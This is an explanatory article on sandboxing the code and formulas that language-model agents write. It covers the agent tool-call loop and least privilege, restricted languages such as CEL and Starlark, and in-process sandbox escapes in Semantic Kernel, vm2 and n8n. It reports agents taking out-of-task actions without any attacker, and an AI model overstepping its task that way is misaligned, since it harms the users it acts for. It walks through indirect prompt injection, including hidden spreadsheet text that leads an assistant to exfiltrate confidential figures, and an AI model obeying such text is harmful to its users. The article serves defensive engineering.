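# Sandboxing code and formulas that language model agents ask to run

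## What agents run, and what can go wrong

A language model takes in text and produces text, but people often ask for things that need more than that, such as adding up ten thousand rows, drawing a chart, or renaming the files in a folder. So developers connect the model to tools, which are programs that act on its output, and the result is an agent. An agent handles many of these requests by having the model write code, which a computer then runs.

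Running code that nobody has reviewed is an old problem, and the usual answer is a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can call, use and reach. The sandbox protects the host, meaning the machine and the program that surrounds the model. A sandbox escape occurs when code inside the sandbox has an effect outside it that the sandbox should have prevented. Agents make the problem worse because the text that shapes their code may come from a web page, a shared file or a stranger, so the user often doesn't know what the code will be or who influenced it.

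### From a request to running code

Suppose a finance manager has the company's confidential financial model in one tab of a workbook and has just imported a table of industry growth figures into another. The manager asks the spreadsheet's assistant to compare the company's growth with the industry's.

The model cannot do this alone. "The model never runs anything on its own" is how Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, puts the basic rule. A separate program, part of the host, does the running, and the two take turns:

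1. The host program assembles a prompt. It contains the manager's request, the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the parameters it takes, and any text the agent has retrieved, such as cells from the workbook.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request: the name of a tool, with a value for each parameter. The value may be a number, a file name or an entire script.
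3. The host program extracts those values and runs the operation.
4. The host program adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer and no further tool call.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. Its standard tool takes a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a folder to run it in and a time limit. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user, so nobody is likely to read them all. Each new prompt includes the conversation so far, including earlier tool output, so a sentence that entered with the industry table in step 1 can still influence code that the model writes much later.

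Whoever runs a tool has to contain it. Anthropic runs some tools on its own servers, including one for executing code, while developers run others, such as the shell tool, on their own machines. This responsibility is easy to overlook when an agent has many tools. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in shell tool, so tools that a user adds from elsewhere need separate protection.

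### Formulas, expressions and scripts

The code in a tool call may be a few characters or a few hundred lines long, and its length is a poor guide to what it can do.

A formula is a short calculation that sits in a cell or field until an application evaluates it. For the finance manager, the assistant might write one that computes growth as (later revenue − earlier revenue) / earlier revenue. A formula can do only what the application's built-in functions can do, but some of those functions do more than calculate. In October 2025, Anthropic's help page for Claude for Excel grouped spreadsheet functions by effect, under headings that included external data fetching, command execution and file system access. Anthropic also advised users not to use Claude for Excel with spreadsheets from untrusted outside sources.

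An expression is a piece of code that yields a value, such as a filter that keeps only companies above a certain revenue, or a parameter in an automated workflow. The program that evaluates an expression determines what it can do. Some evaluators handle only comparisons and arithmetic. Others run the text as Python or JavaScript, so a line that looks like a filter can do anything the language allows.

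A script is a program in a general-purpose language such as Python, JavaScript or a shell language. It can load libraries, read and delete files, contact other computers and start other programs. These abilities make scripts useful to an agent, so blocking all of them would make scripts useless.

A process is a running program with its own area of memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and it controls memory, files, devices and processes. A process can calculate freely within its own memory, but to open a file or a network connection it must send the kernel a request, called a system call. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* defines the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Programmers usually use library functions that make system calls for them.

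A defender can therefore intervene in two places. They can withhold the language's functions that lead to dangerous system calls, or refuse the system calls themselves, whatever function led to them. Neither measure stops an infinite loop, because a process can waste processor time without making a system call.

The risk also depends on which process evaluates the code. An application usually evaluates formulas and expressions inside its own process, so code that escapes the evaluator has all the application's permissions. A host program can run a script in a separate process, which the operating system can confine independently of the host program.

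### Where harmful code comes from

The most obvious source of harmful code is a hostile user. A company that offers the public an assistant that runs code is in effect letting strangers use its computer, and some of them will ask for code that attacks it.

Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. A model may misread a request and delete the wrong folder, or do work that nobody asked for. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the boundary between agents and the machines they act on. One measurement in the review found that agents took actions outside their task at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting, with no attacker involved. This is good evidence that agents overstep on their own, but weak evidence of how often they cause harm, because it counts actions whether or not they did damage. None of the access-control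 papers in the review addressed the problem.

The remaining source, which is peculiar to agents, is untrusted text, meaning any content the agent reads that its user or operator did not write or check. It causes harm through prompt injection, which is text in the model's input that the model follows as an instruction against its user's or operator's intent. Researchers first studied this as something a user types into a chatbot to override its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by someone other than the user. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that an attacker plants in material an application is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. The attacker does not need direct access to the victim's system, because the victim's own assistant fetches the instructions.

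Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions placed in retrieved text could affect Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant built on GPT-4, and tools that complete programmers' code. Instructions on a web page affected Bing Chat even when the user could not see them. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. A language model receives both as one stream of text, whereas a carefully written conventional program keeps its code and data apart. They concluded that a model processing untrusted text resembles a computer running arbitrary code, and they expected the danger to grow as agents gained autonomy. The systems they attacked are long out of date, but current agents still feed retrieved text and instructions to the model together.

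The finance manager's workbook is a case of this kind, because the industry table came from outside and contains hidden instructions for the assistant. The main details match an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated against the spreadsheet assistant of the finance company Ramp. A user with a confidential financial model imported a sheet of industry growth statistics, and text concealed in the sheet led the assistant to insert a formula that could send the confidential figures out, without needing the user's approval. The user had asked for nothing unusual, and the attacker only needed to get the table imported.

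### What the harm looks like

The code can damage the host by deleting or altering files, or by installing a program that remains after the task is over. It can also exfiltrate data, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. This is the harm in the workbook, and it can happen without any damage to the machine.

Code can also exhaust resources by filling memory or a disk, or by running until somebody stops it. The loop around an agent's model can exhaust them too. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds models, points out that an agent without explicit limits can cycle indefinitely, run up costs through tool calls, or keep starting further agents. Production systems therefore cap the number of steps, how many levels deep agents can start other agents, the cost of each step and the time.

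Misuse of the user's authority is harder to spot. An agent often acts with its user's logins and permissions. If injected text leads it to send an email or change a record, every identity check succeeds because the user is allowed to do those things. This is an old problem in computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that the biggest complication of a shared computer is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. With an agent, the legitimate user may not know that anything has happened.

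### Why designers treat the model's output as an attacker's

One response to these risks is to train the model to ignore injected instructions. Better training presumably helps, but a host that relies on it is safe only if the model judges every case correctly. In a 2026 account of flaws in its own framework for building agents, Microsoft gave the opposite rule: "Any tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input."

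A model's output depends on everything in its prompt, which may include untrusted text. A tool call carries no reliable record of which part of the prompt led to which parameter, so the host program cannot determine whether a value came from the user's request or from a stranger's web page. It therefore has to apply the same checks to both.

The rule covers even values that don't look like code. In one of the flaws, the Semantic Kernel framework pasted a parameter, the city name in a hotel search, into a line of Python and then ran that line. Microsoft compares such mistakes to those of early web applications, which passed whatever a visitor typed into a form straight to a database. According to Microsoft, the model did its job of turning language into tool calls, and the fault was in the software that trusted the result.

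The rule requires that a parameter's value be harmless even if an attacker chose it. The host program doesn't have to refuse parameters, most of which are innocent in most sessions. For many tools the rule is easy to meet. A city name, for example, can go into a comparison as plain data. The rule is much harder to meet when the parameter is a script, because a script is meant to perform actions, so the environment it runs in has to make it safe. Rashidi separates what a model is persuaded to decide from what happens when the decision reaches the operating system. Even a well-behaved model can do damage if nothing constrains its actions. If the system blocks the action that a successful injection leads to, the attacker gains nothing.

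### Two older principles

The constraints are based on ideas that researchers set out in the 1970s, when people already shared large computers and ran one another's programs.

Under least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when a privilege has been misused. The growth comparison only has to read two ranges of cells, do some arithmetic and write a result, so it does not need the web. If the assistant's formulas cannot reach the web, the hidden instructions may still fool the model, but the formula it writes as a result will not send any data out.

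Other jobs do need a network connection. If the manager had asked for the latest industry figures from a website, the same task would have required both confidential data and a connection, and least privilege would have permitted both. Lampson (1973) analysed this situation in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote, and wants to be sure that it passes the data to nobody else. Lampson observed that wrong answers are evidence that a service works badly, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

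Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds of channel. A storage channel is something the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a file. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for the service, in which a program could encode a little of the customer's data. A covert channel is one that was never intended to carry information. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can detect the changes in speed. For an agent's code, the legitimate channel to worry about is an ordinary web request, because it sends information as well as retrieving it.

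Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would stop leaks, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. He proposed instead confining every untrusted program that the first one calls, and letting the customer determine all input to the legitimate and covert channels. He conceded that enforcing this on covert channels might take substantial resources, and that a customer who could accept some leakage might settle for a limit on how much data those channels carry. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Modern sandboxes similarly can close high-capacity channels but mostly leave low-capacity ones open.

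### The order of work

Defenders can start by restricting what the code may call, for example by letting a spreadsheet formula do arithmetic but not make web requests. They can limit its time, memory and output, since even pure arithmetic can run forever. They can isolate it from the host in a container, which shares the host's kernel, or in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. They can also control what crosses that boundary, including files, passwords and network traffic going out and untrusted text coming in. Finally, they can test the sandbox by attacking it, since ordinary use rarely includes attempts to escape.

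## Restricting expressions to permitted operations

The easiest way to make an agent's code safe is to reduce how much code the agent needs to write. When someone asks a travel assistant for hotels in Paris, the model only has to supply the word "Paris", which the host can use to select records by city. If the host accepts only that word, there is no model-written code to sandbox.

Some requests combine several conditions, as when a traveller wants hotels in Paris or Lyon that cost under €150 and aren't near the airport. A developer can handle such requests in roughly three ways: write a fixed function and let the model fill in the values, let the model write in a small expression language that can do little, or let it write in a general language such as Python and refuse anything outside a permitted subset. A larger language lets the model express more, but it also gives the developer more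 to get right.

### Passing a value as data

The developer writes a fixed function once to return every record whose city equals `wanted`. The model supplies the value of `wanted`. The computer compares that value with each record's city character by character and never parses it as code, so the value cannot change what the function does.

The alternative is to build the code for each request by pasting the value into a template, but this can fail when the value contains an apostrophe. For Paris, the template produces `x.city == 'Paris'`, where `x` is the record being checked. This works, and the template will probably pass every test that a developer writes with ordinary city names. If a user looks for a hotel in L'Aquila, however, the template produces `x.city == 'L'Aquila'`. In Python, the apostrophe after the L ends the string, so the parser treats what follows as code and reports an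 error.

The mistake is a nuisance for this user, but it is also a security flaw because part of the city name has become part of the program. An attacker who controls the name can choose one that leaves valid code after the apostrophe, and the evaluator will run it. If the host passes the name as data instead, the apostrophe is an ordinary character and the search finds L'Aquila.

A developer can also keep the template and convert each value into a correctly quoted literal before pasting it in. This is safe as long as the conversion handles every character that has a special meaning in the language. Passing the value as a variable avoids the conversion and any mistakes in it.

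A value passed as data can still be harmful. If a function treats it as a file path, the value determines which file the function accesses. CVE-2026-25592, a flaw in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, let the model choose where on the host a file transfer wrote its output, even though no value was pasted into code.

A fixed function can handle only the requests its developer expected. Each new kind of filter needs another parameter, and a request that combines "or" with "not" is hard to express with a few parameters.

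### Common Expression Language

Common Expression Language (CEL) is a small language for conditions and calculations that a larger program evaluates. According to Debian's copy of the language definition, one of CEL's main applications is running untrusted expressions "with reliable containment".

CEL also lets the host pass values as data, separately from the expression. An example in *Common Expression Language*, a guide with code in Go, tests whether a name starts with a certain path followed by a group, where the name and group are both variables. The host parses and type-checks the expression once, then reuses it with different values. A hotel filter could work the same way, with `city == wanted` as the expression and L'Aquila as the value of `wanted`.

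A CEL program is a single expression. The grammar has no assignment, no loop statement and no way to define a function, so an author cannot write a recursive function. Iteration comes only from macros, a few built-in forms that loop over a list or a map (a table of keys and values). `all` and `exists` test the items, `filter` keeps some of them and `map` transforms each one. A macro goes through an existing collection and then stops, so every expression in the core language finishes.

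This guarantee rules out some calculations. An expression can pick out the hotels under €150, but it cannot repeat a calculation until the answer stops changing, which is the usual way to find a rate of return. No macro adds up a list either, so an author who wants a total needs the host to supply a function for it.

CEL expressions also have no side effects. An expression computes an output from its inputs and cannot alter a record, write a file or send a message. A host can therefore run a filter over every record, in any order, without the filter changing anything. An expression also cannot save an intermediate result for the next evaluation. It generally cannot catch errors either, although "and" and "or" ignore an error on one side when the other side determines the result. If a record might lack a field, the expression has to test for the field before using it.

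These guarantees hold for the core language, but a host can add its own functions. The language definition requires these functions to have no observable side effects, and their developers are responsible for meeting that requirement. If a host adds a function for fetching web pages, every expression can access the web. Evolveum, which makes the identity-management system midPoint, based its own expression language on CEL. Its *MidPoint Expression Language (MEL) Design Notes* limit expressions to functions that developers have explicitly allowed, with no general access to Java libraries or the operating system's files.

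An expression that always finishes may still take far too long. The language definition for Google's CEL gives more qualified limits on time and memory than the project's page, *Common Expression Language*, which says that CEL evaluates "in linear time". Let P be the size of the expression without its literals (the values written out in it), and let I be the combined size of those literals and the values that the host passes in. If an expression uses no macros and only functions with ordinary time and memory use, its time and memory grow at most in proportion to P × I. Repeatedly joining pieces of text can make both grow with the square of P.

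Nested macros can make evaluation time grow exponentially with the depth of nesting. Suppose a test over a two-item list contains another such test, and so on for 30 levels. The innermost test can then run 2³⁰ times, about a billion, although the expression is short. Applications can limit the nesting of macros or switch them off, and some implementations also let the host cap how much computation an evaluation uses.

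### Starlark

Starlark, a dialect of Python designed for the software build tool Bazel, is less restrictive. It has variables, functions, conditions and `for` loops. Google's *Starlark in Go*, the specification of one implementation, allows loops only over finite sequences, and by default a function that calls itself stops with an error. Every program in the core language therefore ends. This also means that Starlark is not Turing complete, so it cannot perform some computations that Python can.

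The natural way to process data of unknown depth, such as nested lists, is with a function that calls itself on each inner list. In Starlark, the programmer has to use a loop instead and set a maximum number of iterations in advance.

The guarantee also depends on how the developer configures the interpreter. The Go implementation has a switch that permits recursion, and a host can add sequence types whose length is unknown in advance. A loop over such a sequence never finishes if the sequence is endless. Even with the default settings, three nested loops, each over a million items, take 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years at a billion steps a second.

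Core Starlark cannot reach files, the network or the system clock, and the same program gives the same result every time. An author who needs today's date has to get it from the host. Once a module (one file of code) has finished running, the interpreter also freezes its global values, so code that loads them later cannot change them. An author who wants to modify a shared list has to copy it first.

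Because of this isolation, Starlark's project page states, "It is safe to execute untrusted code." The claim is fair for files and the network but too strong for time and memory. It also cannot cover functions that the host adds, since these may have side effects on the application, as Starlark's Go specification acknowledges.

A smaller drawback is that Starlark lacks some Python features. Bazel's *Starlark Language* lists the omissions, which include classes, exceptions, `while`, Python's ordinary `import` and chained comparisons such as `1 < x < 5`. A language model trained on a lot of Python may well use these anyway, and the code will then fail until the model rewrites it.

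### Checking a syntax tree

A developer whose application is already in Python may prefer to keep Python's notation and permit only a small part of it. The usual method works on the syntax tree, the structure that a parser builds from code, with one node for each operation, name or value:

1. The host parses the expression into a tree without running any of it.
2. It visits every node in the tree.
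3. It compares each node with an allow-list of node types. It also compares every name, every field and every function in a call with allow-lists of their own. If anything is missing from the lists, the host refuses the whole expression.
4. It evaluates the tree that passed.

For `x.city == 'Paris'`, the check has four things to consider:

| Node | Text in the filter | What the host permits |
|---|---|---|
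| Comparison | `==` | equal, unequal, less than, greater than |
| Field access | `.city` | the hotel record's own fields, such as city and price |
| Name | `x` | `x` and no other name |
| Literal | `'Paris'` | text and numbers |

Everything in the filter is on the lists, so the host evaluates it. An expression to open a file would contain a call to a function that is not on the lists, so the host would refuse it before running any part of it.

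The check has to cover every node in the expression's syntax tree, because a dangerous call can be nested deep inside a comparison that looks harmless. It also has to reject any node type it does not recognise. New versions of Python sometimes add syntax, and an allow-list written earlier rejects the new node types until someone decides to allow them.

Checking the tree cannot fix the L'Aquila mistake. When the parser reads the pasted text, the apostrophe ends the city name early, and the resulting tree doesn't show which nodes came from the developer's template and which from the model's value. The host would still refuse an attempt to open a file. But if the pasted value added a condition made entirely of permitted comparisons, the filter would pass the check and could return records that the developer meant to hide. A developer who checks the tree should therefore still pass the values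 as data.

### The Semantic Kernel filter flaw

A flaw in Semantic Kernel involved both a pasted value and a blocklist. Developers using the framework used to filter a search by calling a method such as `equal_to` with a field name and a value. In June 2025, Microsoft replaced these filter objects with lambdas, which are short, unnamed Python functions. The new filters were "highly expressive", as Microsoft (2025) described them, but they were also code.

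The flaw was in the Python version of the framework, in the default filter of its in-memory vector store. The filter narrows down the records with an exact comparison, and the store then ranks them by how close their meaning is to a query. To make the comparison, the framework pasted the city name supplied by the model into the text of a lambda, which Python then evaluated. The model still supplied only a value, as it did with `equal_to`, but that value became part of the code.

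An agent was exposed if an attacker could influence its input and its search tool used this store with the default settings. Microsoft built a hotel finder to demonstrate this. A single prompt started another program on the machine running the agent, without a malicious attachment or a memory error.

The developers had put three defences around the evaluation. The framework accepted only lambdas, searched each lambda's syntax tree for names on a blocklist, and then ran it without Python's built-in functions, such as those for opening files and printing.

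All three failed:

- The test for a lambda looked only at the outermost node, which was still a lambda whatever the pasted value had put inside it.
- The blocklist lacked several names that the attack used. The search also examined only two types of node, so code could have reached a forbidden item through a different notation, although the attack did not need to.
- Removing the built-in functions made no difference. Ordinary Python values are connected to the rest of the interpreter, and code can follow those connections without calling a built-in function by name.

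MITRE published the official record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), on 19 February 2026 as CVE-2026-26030. The flaw has a severity score of 10 out of 10 and affects versions before 1.39.4. The record's advice for anyone who can't upgrade is to avoid the in-memory store in production. An assessment the day after publication listed no known exploitation, and Microsoft published its detailed account in May.

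### Which layer of the repair protects

In its May account, Microsoft describes a repair in four layers:

1. An allow-list of node types permits comparisons, "and" and "or", arithmetic, literals and similar safe constructs.
2. An allow-list of functions limits what a call may invoke.
3. A blocklist of attributes refuses those that lead from a value into Python's class hierarchy. An attribute is anything that code reaches with a dot, so `.city` is one too.
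4. A restriction on names permits the lambda's own parameter, such as `x`, and no other bare name.

Layers 1, 2 and 4 are allow-lists, and they probably provide most of the protection. Together they stop an expression from naming or calling a dangerous function. But a filter has to read `x.city`, so the repair must permit some attribute access, and the same notation reaches attributes that have nothing to do with hotels. Only the blocklist in layer 3 separates the two kinds of attribute, so this part of the repair still depends on somebody having thought of every dangerous name.

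Some evidence suggests that this point mattered. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), an entry in a database of advisories, links to a code change that blocks dangerous attribute names, and the security firm Miggo describes the patch as a new blocklist of attributes. The notes for version 1.39.2, two releases before the patch, include a change that "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores, as reproduced by NewReleases. It is unclear from the notes what the developers inverted. If they switched from a blocklist to an allow-list, the allow-list alone was not enough, because version 1.39.2 is still listed as affected. That reading is a guess from a one-line note, but it is consistent with the gap that attribute access leaves.

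An allow-list of fields would close the gap. A store of hotels, for example, could accept only the fields that a hotel record has. CEL does something similar with structured records whose fields the host has declared. Selecting an undeclared field is an error, so nobody has to list the dangerous ones.

None of the four layers changes how the framework pastes the value into the lambda. In a later copy of the source code, hosted by Morph, the framework first passes the value through a function called `_format_filter_literal`. Judging by its name, this function writes the value as a correctly quoted literal. If so, a search for L'Aquila works, and an apostrophe can no longer turn the rest of the name into code. This is the more basic repair for a search by city, since the model never needed to write code for it. The four layers are still useful for filters that arrive as whole expressions, and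 as a safeguard if the conversion has a mistake.

### Why blocklists fail

Microsoft calls blocklists in languages like Python "inherently fragile". Such languages offer many routes to the same operation. A program can call a function by name, reach it through an object that holds a reference to it, look it up using text it assembles while running, or get it from a library that has already loaded it. A blocklist has to cover every route, including any that a new version of the language or a newly installed library adds, because an attacker needs only one that it misses. The workflow tool n8n, which evaluates expressions as JavaScript, has had similar flaws.

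Allow-lists contain mistakes too, but people notice them sooner. If a developer forgets to permit "less than", the first user who filters by price gets an error and complains. Forgetting to block a dangerous name doesn't break any ordinary filter, so the first person to find the omission may be an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder made this argument in 1975 under the name "fail-safe defaults", another of their eight design principles.

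Disabling a language feature can prevent an unwanted behavior when that feature is the only way to produce it. In CEL, macros are the only source of exponential running time in the core language, so a host can eliminate that risk by disabling them. Removing a few names from Python does not provide the same guarantee.

An allow-list can also fail if its entries are too powerful. Permitting one function that evaluates text as code, or that returns an object with access to the rest of the interpreter, restores access to everything the list was meant to block. Even permitted arithmetic can take a lot of time and memory, for instance when an expression raises one large number to the power of another. A short list of weak operations is easier to review than a long one, which is a reason to add functions only when a task requires them.

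### When the task needs more language

Small languages leave more work to the people who write in them. GitLab's *The CI Steps Expression Language* proposes extending its build system's expression language, which could look up a value and do little else. The proposal says that authors had to convert the output of one step into the input of the next themselves, which slowed them down and made steps harder to reuse when the formats did not match. It adds text manipulation, arithmetic, comparisons, logic and function calls. It also requires a written grammar, so that people can review the language before anyone implements it. This seems a sensible way to extend a language, because people can decide on each addition separately.

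Agents create an even stronger need for general code. Someone may ask an assistant to research a dozen topics, drop the duplicates and write a report from what remains. If the model can make only one fixed tool call at a time, each intermediate result has to go back through it before the next step, whereas a program it writes can call several tools, process their results, branch and loop. No developer can foresee every such combination and write a function for it, and a filter language doesn't help.

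Code written in a richer language can also be checked before it runs. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes ordinary Scala, a general-purpose language with strict types. The developer's program contains a placeholder that describes a task in plain language and specifies the type of result expected, such as a whole number or a list. The model writes code to fill the placeholder, and the compiler checks all of that code in context before any of it runs, as if the developer had typed it there. If the code uses an unavailable name or produces the wrong type, the system runs none of it and returns the compiler's errors to the model for another attempt.

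In one example, a balance starts at 100. The model's code subtracts 50, then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects the code before it runs, so the balance stays at 100. A system that detected the error only while running the code would already have changed the balance.

Type checks of this kind catch mistakes, but code can have the right type and still send a file to a stranger. For permissions, Zhao and colleagues rely on an optional Scala feature called capture checking. If a tool uses the network, its type records this, and code can call the tool only if the developer has made the network available at that placeholder. The names available to the code therefore act as an allow-list, although the model can combine them with loops, conditions and functions of its own. LACUNA is designed to limit what injected text can do by influencing the model, not to prevent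 the influence itself.

The restrictions appear to reduce the agent's usefulness only modestly. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code the model wrote, and the agent needed an average of 0.7 retries per question. On τ²-bench, the system solved 76.0% of the 392 tasks across four domains with a capable model, about as many as an ordinary agent. These benchmarks measure whether an agent completes its tasks, so they are poor evidence of how well the permissions stop an attacker.

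The guarantee also depends on a good deal of trusted software, including the compiler, the program that runs the checked code and the developer's own program. It does not limit running time, since the model may write an endless loop or keep requesting further model calls. LACUNA therefore has a configurable cap on how deeply those calls can nest. The developer must still decide what the model can access, because code that misuses a permitted function will pass every check.

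## Restricting a full programming language from within

LACUNA can reject faulty code before it runs because Scala's compiler determines the type of every expression in it. Python and JavaScript, which agents write far more often, give a host much less to check. Many developers have therefore run code written in the full language inside the application's own process and tried to remove the dangerous features. People keep building these in-process sandboxes, despite their poor record, because they start immediately, share data easily with the application and need no extra infrastructure.

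### Why hiding functions is fragile

Hosts usually hide dangerous functions and search the code for forbidden names, the same defences that failed in Semantic Kernel. Many also refuse to load certain libraries, and some rewrite the code so that a check runs whenever it looks up a property by a name computed at run time.

Hiding a function removes a name for it, but the function stays in memory because the application and its libraries still use it. Other objects also stay linked to it. In Python, even the text `'Paris'` is an object with a link to its type, and types are linked to other types. A function is linked to the module that defines it. Debuggers, error messages and many libraries rely on these links, so the language's designers can't simply remove them.

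JavaScript has a similar structure. Most objects inherit from a shared parent called a prototype, which is how every list gets its sort method. If the host passes one of its own objects to the sandboxed code, the code may be able to follow the inheritance back to the host's standard objects, and from there reach functions that can do anything the host can. The code may also be able to alter a prototype, which would affect every object in the process that inherits from it.

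Permitted libraries can also give code a way out of the sandbox. Agenta, a platform for developing applications based on language models, ran its users' evaluation code through RestrictedPython, a tool that permits only part of Python. According to DevGuard's *PYSEC-2026-6* (2026), Agenta had wrongly listed the numerical library numpy as a safe package, which let authenticated users bypass the sandbox. The flaw scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity and was fixed in version 0.48.1. Numpy is a large library that can read and write files as well as do arithmetic.

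### What the maintainers concluded

Python once included its own in-process sandbox, a module called rexec. Python's developers disabled it in version 2.3, in 2003. They explained in the release notes that a redesign of Python's classes had created new ways to break out, and that nobody had the time or interest to fix them. They removed the module in Python 3.

Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, tried again with pysandbox. After about three years of work, he told his colleagues in 2013 that the project was broken by design. Code could escape in too many ways through the features that let a Python program examine itself, and the protections against this had made ordinary code hard to write. He abandoned pysandbox and advised people to run Python itself inside an external sandbox.

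In JavaScript the best-known attempt was vm2, a library for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The maintainers discontinued it in 2023 after a series of escapes. They warned that the library "contains critical security issues and should not be used for production" and suggested moving to another library, isolated-vm. Yarn's *@n8n/vm2* reproduces their notice from a copy that n8n kept. The lead maintainer later resumed work on vm2, and another critical escape, CVE-2026-22709, became public in January 2026.

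Node.js also has a built-in module, `vm`, which gives code its own set of global variables. People have mistaken it for a sandbox because of its name. Its documentation, *VM (executing JavaScript)*, warns that `vm` "is not a security mechanism" and tells developers not to run untrusted code with it.

Java's Security Manager was more thorough. Java's own libraries called it before they opened a file or a network connection, and it checked the permissions of all the code in the chain of calls that led there. It dates from the first version of Java, when browsers ran small Java programs from web pages. Java's developers marked it for removal in Java 17, in 2021, and permanently disabled it in Java 24, in 2025. They said that hardly anyone used it to protect server software and that it took a lot of work to maintain. Stinner's complaint was different, but the maintenance work also counts against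 the approach, because somebody has to keep the checks in every library correct.

### n8n's expressions

n8n is a tool for automating work across applications. A user arranges steps into a workflow and fills in their parameters with short JavaScript expressions, for example one that takes the email address from the previous step. The workflows can include agents, and n8n stores the logins for the services that they use.

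On 19 December 2025 a critical flaw in the evaluation of these expressions became public as CVE-2025-68613. According to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, expressions could run in a context "not sufficiently isolated from the underlying runtime". Any user who could edit a workflow could run code with all the permissions of the n8n process. Versions 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0 added restrictions on what an expression could do. In March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited and set a two-week deadline for dealing with it.

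The safeguards lasted a few weeks before the security firm JFrog revealed two further sandbox escapes in n8n on 27 January 2026 (SC Media, *Two n8n sandbox escape vulnerabilities allow RCE*). The more relevant one again let an expression run code on n8n's main server, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-1470* (2026) lists it with a score of 9.9. In February, n8n's *Security Advisory* announced patches for "additional exploits" in expression evaluation found since the December flaw. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25049* also gives that batch a 9.9. OSV's *GHSA-vpcf-gvg4-6qwr* (2026), published on 25 February, describes another batch, CVE-2026-27577, with nearly the same wording and the same score.

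More flaws followed in July. NVD's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026) traces one to the part of the filter that handles property names computed while the expression runs. GitLab's *GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m* (2026) describes another that involved arrow functions, a short way to write a function. Both let an expression run commands on the host. The Hacker News (2026) cited the firm Security Joes as saying this could expose the key n8n uses to encrypt its stored logins, and therefore the logins themselves.

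The filter had to handle each of JavaScript's many notations correctly. Computed names and arrow functions caused problems in July, as did class fields and the notation for spreading a list into its items in September. Each patch closed the route that somebody had reported, but the routes were dangerous because the expression and the server shared one set of objects, and no patch changed that.

All these flaws required an account with permission to edit workflows, and n8n's interim advice was to give that permission only to fully trusted people. That advice offers less protection when a language model fills in the parameters, because a model that has read untrusted text can write a malicious expression on behalf of a trusted user. The advisories don't describe an attack of that kind, but the expression would reach the same evaluator.

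### Moving expressions into a V8 isolate

n8n changed the arrangement in version 2.35.0, which n8n's *Release notes* date to 11 August 2026. According to n8n's *Expression engine*, the server now evaluates expressions by default in an engine called `vm`, and version 1.123.73 brought the same change to the older 1.x series. Earlier versions defaulted to an engine that n8n now calls `legacy`, which runs expressions "without isolation". n8n has deprecated it and plans to remove it.

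Socket's *@n8n/expression-runtime*, a copy of the new engine's package page, shows that n8n built the engine on isolated-vm, the library that the vm2 notice recommended. The engine's name is unfortunate because it does not use the Node.js module that its maintainers warn about. V8 is the JavaScript engine inside both Chrome and Node.js, and an isolate is a separate instance of V8 with its own heap, the area of memory that holds a program's objects. However many links between objects the code in a new isolate follows, it reaches only objects in the same isolate. As the security firm Endor Labs explains, the code starts with none of the host's global objects and no way to load Node's modules.

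An isolate is still part of the host's process, so a bug in V8 could break the separation. Endor Labs notes that Chrome relies mainly on separate processes to keep tabs apart and uses isolates within them. Expressions also need data from outside the isolate. For example, one that reads an email address needs the data from the previous step. Code could also escape through whatever the host provides for fetching that data.

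n8n fixed a flaw of this sort before making the new engine the default. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) reports that an expression could use the engine's access to list items to reach one of the host's built-in objects. It could then alter that object's prototype in the main n8n process and make the server unavailable. The fix came in versions 1.123.67, 2.31.5 and 2.32.1. n8n's advisory on CVE-2026-65591, as reproduced in Corgea's *n8n*, had suggested switching to `vm` as a temporary workaround.

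The table lists this flaw with the others in n8n's expressions. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Two versions of CVSS are in use, and their scores are not interchangeable. For example, CVE-2026-27577 scores 9.9 on one and 9.4 on the other.

| Published | Flaw | What an expression could do | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | CVE-2025-68613 | run code on the host | critical | |
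| 27 January 2026 | CVE-2026-1470 | run code on the host | 9.9 | |
| February 2026 | CVE-2026-25049 | run commands on the host | 9.9 | |
| 25 February 2026 | CVE-2026-27577 | run commands on the host | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 22 July 2026 | CVE-2026-65591 | run code on the host | | 8.9 |
| 22 July 2026 | GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m | run commands on the host | | 8.7 |
| 22 July 2026 | GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh (`vm` engine) | disable the server | 8.1 | |
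| 3 September 2026 | CVE-2026-85165 | alter the host's objects | | 7.2 |
| 8 September 2026 | CVE-2026-86083 (`legacy` engine) | run code on the host | | 7.7 |
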